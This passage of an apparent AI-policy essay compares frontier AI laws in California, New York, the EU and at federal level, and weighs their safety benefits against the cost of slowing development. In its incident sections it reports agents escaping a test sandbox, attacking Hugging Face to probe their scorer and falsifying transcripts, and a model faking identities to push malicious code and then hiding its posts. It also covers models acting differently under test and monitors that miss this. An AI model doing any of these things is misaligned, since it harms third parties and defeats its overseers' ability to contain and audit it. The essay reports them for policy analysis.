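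The larger difference from California may be the regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will have broad powers to write rules as well as enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could make the duties stricter without new legislation.

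### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could pass a law that overrides both state laws, which is called preemption. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit those laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress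 to replace it.

A White House proposal for legislation would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it. The Great American AI Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would replace the state laws it blocks with federal duties.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about frontier safety but would accept federal law overriding state law on more ordinary subjects, such as deepfakes and content labels. A single national rule on labelling would spare companies some paperwork without weakening any protection against catastrophe.

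### Voluntary testing in Washington

The federal government reviews some frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Trump had put off signing a similar policy in May because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the delay to pushback from industry and from David Sacks. Concern about losing the lead thus led to a shorter review, even though the review was voluntary.

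Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the review is because the White House declined to publish the evaluation framework, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But the government could say which risks it tests for, and what happens when a model does badly, without revealing the test questions.

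After the summer's security incidents, the companies made a broader promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. Five of the six companies develop models, while Nvidia mainly supplies the chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to establish:

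- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that the model does not break into computer systems.
- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that colleagues fix the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
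- **The board.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company deals with the problems.

This is close to how banks and listed companies organise audits, and on paper it goes further than SB 53 because it includes an outside check. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. It does not define what an auditor should treat as a failure, nor does it limit the speed of development.

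The signatories also disagree with the White House about what comes next. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The disagreement seems to be over whether the four layers are a draft for a statute or a substitute for one.

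### Mandatory testing in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only binding law among these that requires frontier developers to test their models. Its duties for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025. The strictest ones cover models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. The European Commission can add models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk.

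A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold, or will meet it. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt, and neither are Chinese ones if their developers place them on the European market.

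Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk and includes large-scale effects on public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories write a safety framework, as in California, and decide in advance what level of risk they would accept. They normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, and bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

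OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not those on transparency and copyright, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and find another way to show that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Models that were on the market before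 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's power to withdraw a model brings the AI Act close to licensing, but developers do not need approval before release, as they would under a licence. They can release a model unless the Commission intervenes, and the Commission can remove it only from Europe. It is also uncertain how far the act applies to a model that a company uses only inside its own offices in California, whereas SB 53 explicitly covers internal use.

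Europe has recently loosened other parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament and the member states agreed on its AI provisions in May 2026. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, to August 2028. They did not delay the duties for models with systemic risk, so headlines about Europe retreating on AI regulation are mostly about rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

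The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Its government promised in 2024 to place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has relied on cooperation. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and cannot block their release.

### Proposals for licences and speed limits

Amodei listed five elements for legislation in the November essay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. These cover almost the whole scale, starting at disclosure, so it makes little sense to support or oppose "Amodei's plan" as a whole.

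The risk assessments would extend what California already requires. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that developers would have to assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before anyone outside the company has seen it. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, as bank examiners do, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company's safety practices match what it says about them.

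The testing element goes much further. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

Pacing would work through capability thresholds. In September, Amodei considered either limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research or holding back models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers the second method because it rewards a company for improving its safeguards, while a compute limit slows a careful developer as much as a careless one. But somebody has to measure capability and decide which safeguards are enough, and both are harder than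 counting chips.

Parekh calls the thresholds and the power to block training, taken together, "something close to a license to train". That seems right, and such a system would go much further than anything now in American law. SB 53 lets companies define their own thresholds, whereas under Amodei's principles an agency would apply the thresholds and could stop a company that disagreed from training.

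The speed limit is meant to keep capabilities from advancing faster than people can test them, which could happen if each new model immediately helps to build its successor. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model for research on more capable ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and may lengthen the period later. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

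Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. During the wait, it could still sell the new model or use it for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and wants companies to stop altogether. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would be needed once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The length of the wait therefore determines whether the promise goes only slightly beyond testing or seriously slows development.

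OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed limits on the same day. They asked companies to adopt shared limits on how capable AI becomes and to raise them only as safeguards are shown to work. But they gave the government no role in enforcing the limits, according to Parekh, and did not specify a waiting period. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

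### A ban

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also counts any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower standard than the usual meaning of superintelligence.

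The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had rules and a review process in place. The department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. Individuals could face prison terms that the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors also want the United States to seek a worldwide ban through its foreign policy, but the domestic prohibition would not depend on one.

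The prohibition might apply immediately. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading in a libertarian magazine, points to the bill's list of six "precursor" traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' press release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is right, companies would have to shut down or weaken models they already use. The bill would then ban existing frontier AI as well as a future superintelligence, and sponsors who believe the danger is already present may well intend that.

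Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The new bill would need to define the term, because the larger bill uses it once without defining it. If the definition covered any use of AI in AI research, the ban would stop work that every leading developer now does. Limiting it to systems that build their successors without human involvement would bring the ban closer to Amodei's speed limit, which is meant to prevent the same thing.

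The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but any new AI law will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

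## Do such rules make the developers they bind safer?

The case for a safety law depends on *g*, how much the law cuts the risk from the developers it binds. Nobody has measured *g* for any rule now in force. SB 53 is eleven months old, the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there is no accident rate to compare before and after. The evidence comes from near misses, how companies treat existing rules, and older industries.

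### How a rule can lower risk

Disclosure lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. It helps only if somebody outside has the expertise to notice a gap and the influence to make the company close it.

Safety tests lower risk if a bad result delays or blocks a model's release. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. The index found that xAI had no procedure for how crossing a danger threshold should affect the decision to release a model, so a worrying test result would not necessarily affect that decision.

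Incident reports let one developer learn from another's accident and fix the same fault before the accident happens again. Whistleblower protection matters because engineers usually learn of a problem before any regulator does. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. Formal protection may not be enough, though. The index rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising the company.

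Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent even harms that no inspector has thought of. The incentive is weaker for the largest catastrophes, because no company could pay the damages for millions of deaths, and bankruptcy limits its losses.

Finally, a rule can slow development so that safety research has time to catch up. People also disagree about whether developers would use that time well.

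### What regulation did for medicines and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration limited a disaster by withholding approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. A manufacturer applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data, and the manufacturer withdrew its application after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The agency identified 17 in the United States, where the manufacturer had already given samples to doctors. Kelsey could protect people because she had the power to refuse approval, which no American official has over a frontier AI model. But this was one of the agency's best decisions, and a full assessment of drug approval would also include the patients who waited for useful drugs.

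In American commercial aviation, the risk of death fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. The partnership analysed accident data, identified the most common causes and persuaded airlines to adopt fixes, often voluntarily. New aircraft and new regulations also helped, so binding rules were only one cause of the fall.

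Aviation also shows the risk of regulators relying on the companies they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that Boeing had not fully explained to the agency repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

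Aviation regulators learned from many accidents, each of which harmed only the people on board and nearby. AI developers can also learn from small incidents, but they may not get a second chance after a large loss of control. Near misses are therefore especially valuable, and several occurred in the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly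 with stolen credentials.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account, written by investigators OpenAI invited. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt came from the research group Redwood. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking for ways to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

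None of the rules in force stopped this. SB 53 required OpenAI to have a safety framework that covered internal use, but the law sets no standard for how securely a company must contain a model during a test. KQED found that the law also did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The federal review takes place before release, so it was of little use against an attack that began inside a company's own test. The Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks too late to apply.

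Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI has said it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But even when SB 53 does require a report, the company sends it to the state, and other developers may never see it.

The investigation shows that outside scrutiny is useful, but that relying on a company's invitation weakens it. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could redact confidential information. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their second report, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts, which improved the final account. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.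 A legal duty to admit investigators would remove that concern, because they would not need an invitation, just as American air-crash investigators do not need an airline's permission to begin.

The investigators also found that the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Such falsification is another problem for regulation that relies on inspecting records.

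### The British test of Mythos 5

Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, which it described in its *Incident Report*. It was testing the hacking ability of seven models over 122 runs, with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and an OpenAI model took two.

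In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The institute does not yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. Some tasks contained errors that made them seem impossible to solve as intended, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

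Outside testing revealed something important about the model in this case, but the testers nearly missed it. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until a general security alarm went off on 28 July. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. It had no live monitoring designed for the test, but is now adding it and has tightened its controls on internet access.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. It disclosed three on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January and came to light only in August. SB 53 was already in force in January, but its 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a reporting rule of this kind achieves little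 unless companies are also required to look for incidents.

All of these incidents happened during tests of dangerous abilities, with safeguards deliberately turned off. A law that requires more such tests could cause more incidents unless it also sets standards for containment. Such standards seem achievable, since Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

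### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

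According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company has otherwise answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

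The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. An opponent of new rules could argue from this that existing law is enough. The suit has already revealed one fact that SB 53 had not, the number of incidents. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, too late to stop it, and a court may take years to decide. The suit may still deter careless testing.

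Lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. As of a KQED report in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, though their rivals may have had failures too. A company that sees OpenAI in court has a reason to search its own records less thoroughly. American aviation partly addresses this problem. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

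### Do companies follow the rules they have?

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The group argued that this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

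OpenAI said it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxies. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

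Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to check, so disclosure did some good. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then interpreted it in its own favour, and the model stayed on sale. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a wider pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its cases do not show how often companies keep their commitments.

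The Future of Life Institute's index is a broader, though subjective, measure. It allows a crude comparison from before and after SB 53 took effect, since the previous edition came out in late 2025 and the latest uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| American company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
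| xAI | D | F |

Between editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, one grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same, which gives no sign of a large improvement. The comparison can't isolate the law's effect, because models became more dangerous over the same months and the new edition added measures of military use and past incidents. The institute also campaigns for tougher rules. But it did find that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

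Europe's record is harder to judge. Mistral came last of the nine companies although it signed the Code of Practice, and xAI, which signed the code's safety chapter, also got a failing grade. But these grades predate enforcement and do not measure compliance with the code. Signatories send their model reports to the Commission, so outsiders cannot easily tell what Mistral has done.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law. On this evidence, *g* is probably small for disclosure laws. It could be much larger for a law that sets containment standards and lets officials stop a test or a release, but no country has tried such a law on frontier AI for long enough to find out.

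### What would developers do with extra time?

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, and he wrote in September 2026 that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn from current models how alignment goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

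Anthropic's work on its own incidents gives this view some support. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence to see what would change the model's behaviour. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a recreated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced one of the faults behind the incident, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

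Anthropic made these improvements while developing new models at close to full speed, so a sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a slowdown would help. But a rate of 30 percent is still alarming. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it isn't sure that the lower rate would hold outside a test.

Another objection follows from Amodei's own comparison. If studying the models of 2023 taught researchers little about those of 2026, studying today's models may teach them little about those of 2029. This is a good argument against one long pause at an arbitrary date. It is weaker against shorter waits between generations, because researchers would then study the model that is about to help build the next one.

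A waiting period also doesn't force companies to do safety research. They could instead build data centres and gather training data, then advance faster when the wait ends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, has proposed a partial remedy. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move staff and compute into safety research, society's defences, or spreading existing AI more widely. Only the first two directly reduce catastrophic risk, and a company could satisfy the proposal by moving everything into selling its current models, without making its next model safer.

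The length of the wait between models also matters. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short for such an investigation, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would allow one.

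### How rules can backfire at home

A company can satisfy a disclosure law with paperwork. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. Making promises enforceable can also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold, according to the index. Some blamed competitors, and there is no evidence that SB 53 was the cause. The law does require a company to publish and justify such a change. A minimum standard that the company does not write would be a better remedy, but the legislature would have to keep it current. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to Steptoe's *California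 Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he feared that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also concentrates on the largest models. The worry is more convincing when applied to safety tests. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for misalignment "still nascent", and Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. An official certificate based on such checks could make customers and politicians less careful. But without one, companies would issue the same reassurance themselves, and a regulator can at least require them to state what their tests cannot detect.

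Models can also identify situations as tests, correctly or not. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This suggests they would behave better in a real system, but nobody knows whether they would. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. If a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a possible inspection, regulators who rely on inspections will underestimate the danger.

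The usual reply is to monitor models in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this using the example of an earlier Anthropic model. The company reviewed that model for 24 hours before wide internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. The institute therefore wants regular reauthorisation and live monitoring to play a larger role than tests before release. Monitors can also miss things. One type that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

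Rules that apply at release give companies a reason to keep their strongest models for internal use, where fewer outsiders can examine them. The public would be safer from misuse, but the models could still escape, and the company could use them to build stronger ones. The Institute for Progress adds that a widening gap between internal and public models could give one company great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by making the rules apply when training or internal use begins, as Amodei proposes. SB 53 partly does this by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use.

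Strict rules may also concentrate power by making it too expensive for smaller developers to compete. SB 53 mostly avoids this by exempting companies with smaller revenues from its heaviest duties, and a frontier training run already costs far more than a safety report. Licensing would be a greater worry. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, warns of regulatory capture, and companies have more to gain from capturing an agency that can refuse permission. Having fewer developers would make supervision easier and leave fewer places for a model to escape from, but it would also give the remaining developers more power. People who mainly fear loss of control may welcome that trade, while those who mainly fear domination have reason to insist on strong checks on both the licensed companies and the agency.

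## How much do such rules slow the developers they bind?

The disclosure laws now in force probably slow frontier developers by days or weeks, while some of the proposed speed limits could slow them by a year or more. Nobody has measured either delay directly. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the best-known estimate for the lighter rules.

### Alexander's estimate

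Alexander considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. As an example of their costs, he estimated the cost of testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests, on budgets he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed an AI company would spend $25 million on the same work because companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would cost at most 0.1% as much as the training.

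People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and they suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and location checks on chips, which campaigners would probably want next. The combined 2 percent would cut America's tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02).

That loss is equivalent to a delay of a few days. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, 2 percent is less than a hundredth of a tenfold advantage, so it is worth three to six days. According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and at that rate it grows by 2 percent in a similarly short time, five days.

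Alexander also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might accumulate. Ten rules that each add 10 percent would multiply costs by 2.6, which equals about eight months of growth at the same rate. He agreed that a burden of this size might decide a close race.

His estimate covers only rules for companies that train models. He worries more about laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, whose original text requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they use for decisions discriminates. He thinks such laws could discourage people from using AI at all, and that adoption is the part of the contest where China is strongest.

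### Checking the inputs against 2026 figures

Alexander's figure for METR was somewhat low. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the nonprofit, puts its 2025 operating budget at $8.2 million. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though for a much wider programme that includes investigating incidents and tracking recursive self-improvement.

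Alexander's figure for the training run was far too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, to put the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all of 2026, which has to cover both research and serving customers. Alexander's range is closer to the price of a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt centre at $38 billion, and a company can use it for many training runs.

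Testing that costs $25 million would add 5 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, fifty times Alexander's figure. But the final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

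Testing budgets are annual, so annual spending is the better comparison. The table uses Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 and MiniMax, and Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025, which are based on press reports of the company's projections.

| Developer and type of spending | Amount per year | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.05% |
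| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | 0.06% |
| OpenAI, research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.6% |
| MiniMax, research compute, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 18% |

Alexander's estimate of one thousandth is therefore fairly accurate for the largest developers, although he divided by the wrong number. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, so a fixed testing cost soon shrinks as a share of it. The same cost would be a serious burden for a company the size of MiniMax, which is a good reason for SB 53 to put its heaviest duties only on developers with large revenues.

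### Krishnan's reply

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan is willing to accept 1 to 2 percent as the extra cost, but he objects that the main harm is lost speed. Researchers have to answer evaluators' questions, managers wait for the results, and lawyers discourage choices that would be hard to defend later. Krishnan calls this "coordination friction", and he thinks it matters most if AI is improving itself, because each round of research then speeds up the next.

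His example is the strain that Facebook's legal department puts on the rest of the business. The department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees and has doubled since before the pandemic.

Alexander replied that his 1 percent already includes friction, because the people he consulted had multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for it. Krishnan answered that friction limits how fast an organisation can move, so it makes no sense to add it up like a tax. Neither has measured how much regulation slows an AI company, and Alexander's tenfold allowance comes from a few unnamed insiders.

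The Facebook example is weak evidence of how much such rules slow developers. Krishnan doesn't measure the strain, and his headcount is a rough estimate that includes people who aren't lawyers. Facebook's legal staff also handle privacy, competition, advertising, contracts and lawsuits around the world, which is much more work than complying with a frontier safety law. Krishnan grants that the staff may prevent enough trouble to be worth the slowdown, and that Facebook presumably thinks so.

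French labour law provides a better test of whether indirect costs exceed direct ones. Many of its rules take effect once a company has 50 employees, so Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), compared companies just below that size with others and found that those approaching the threshold innovated less. Overall, the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduced innovation by about 5 percent. This supports Krishnan's general point, but the effect is much smaller than the collapse in speed he fears, and the companies were mostly small.

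SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. That is hard to reconcile with a large slowdown, though it does not show what would have happened without the law. Leading companies already did much of what the law requires. Even outside scrutiny of their internal systems has taken few people. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and METR and Redwood Research each lent one person for a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

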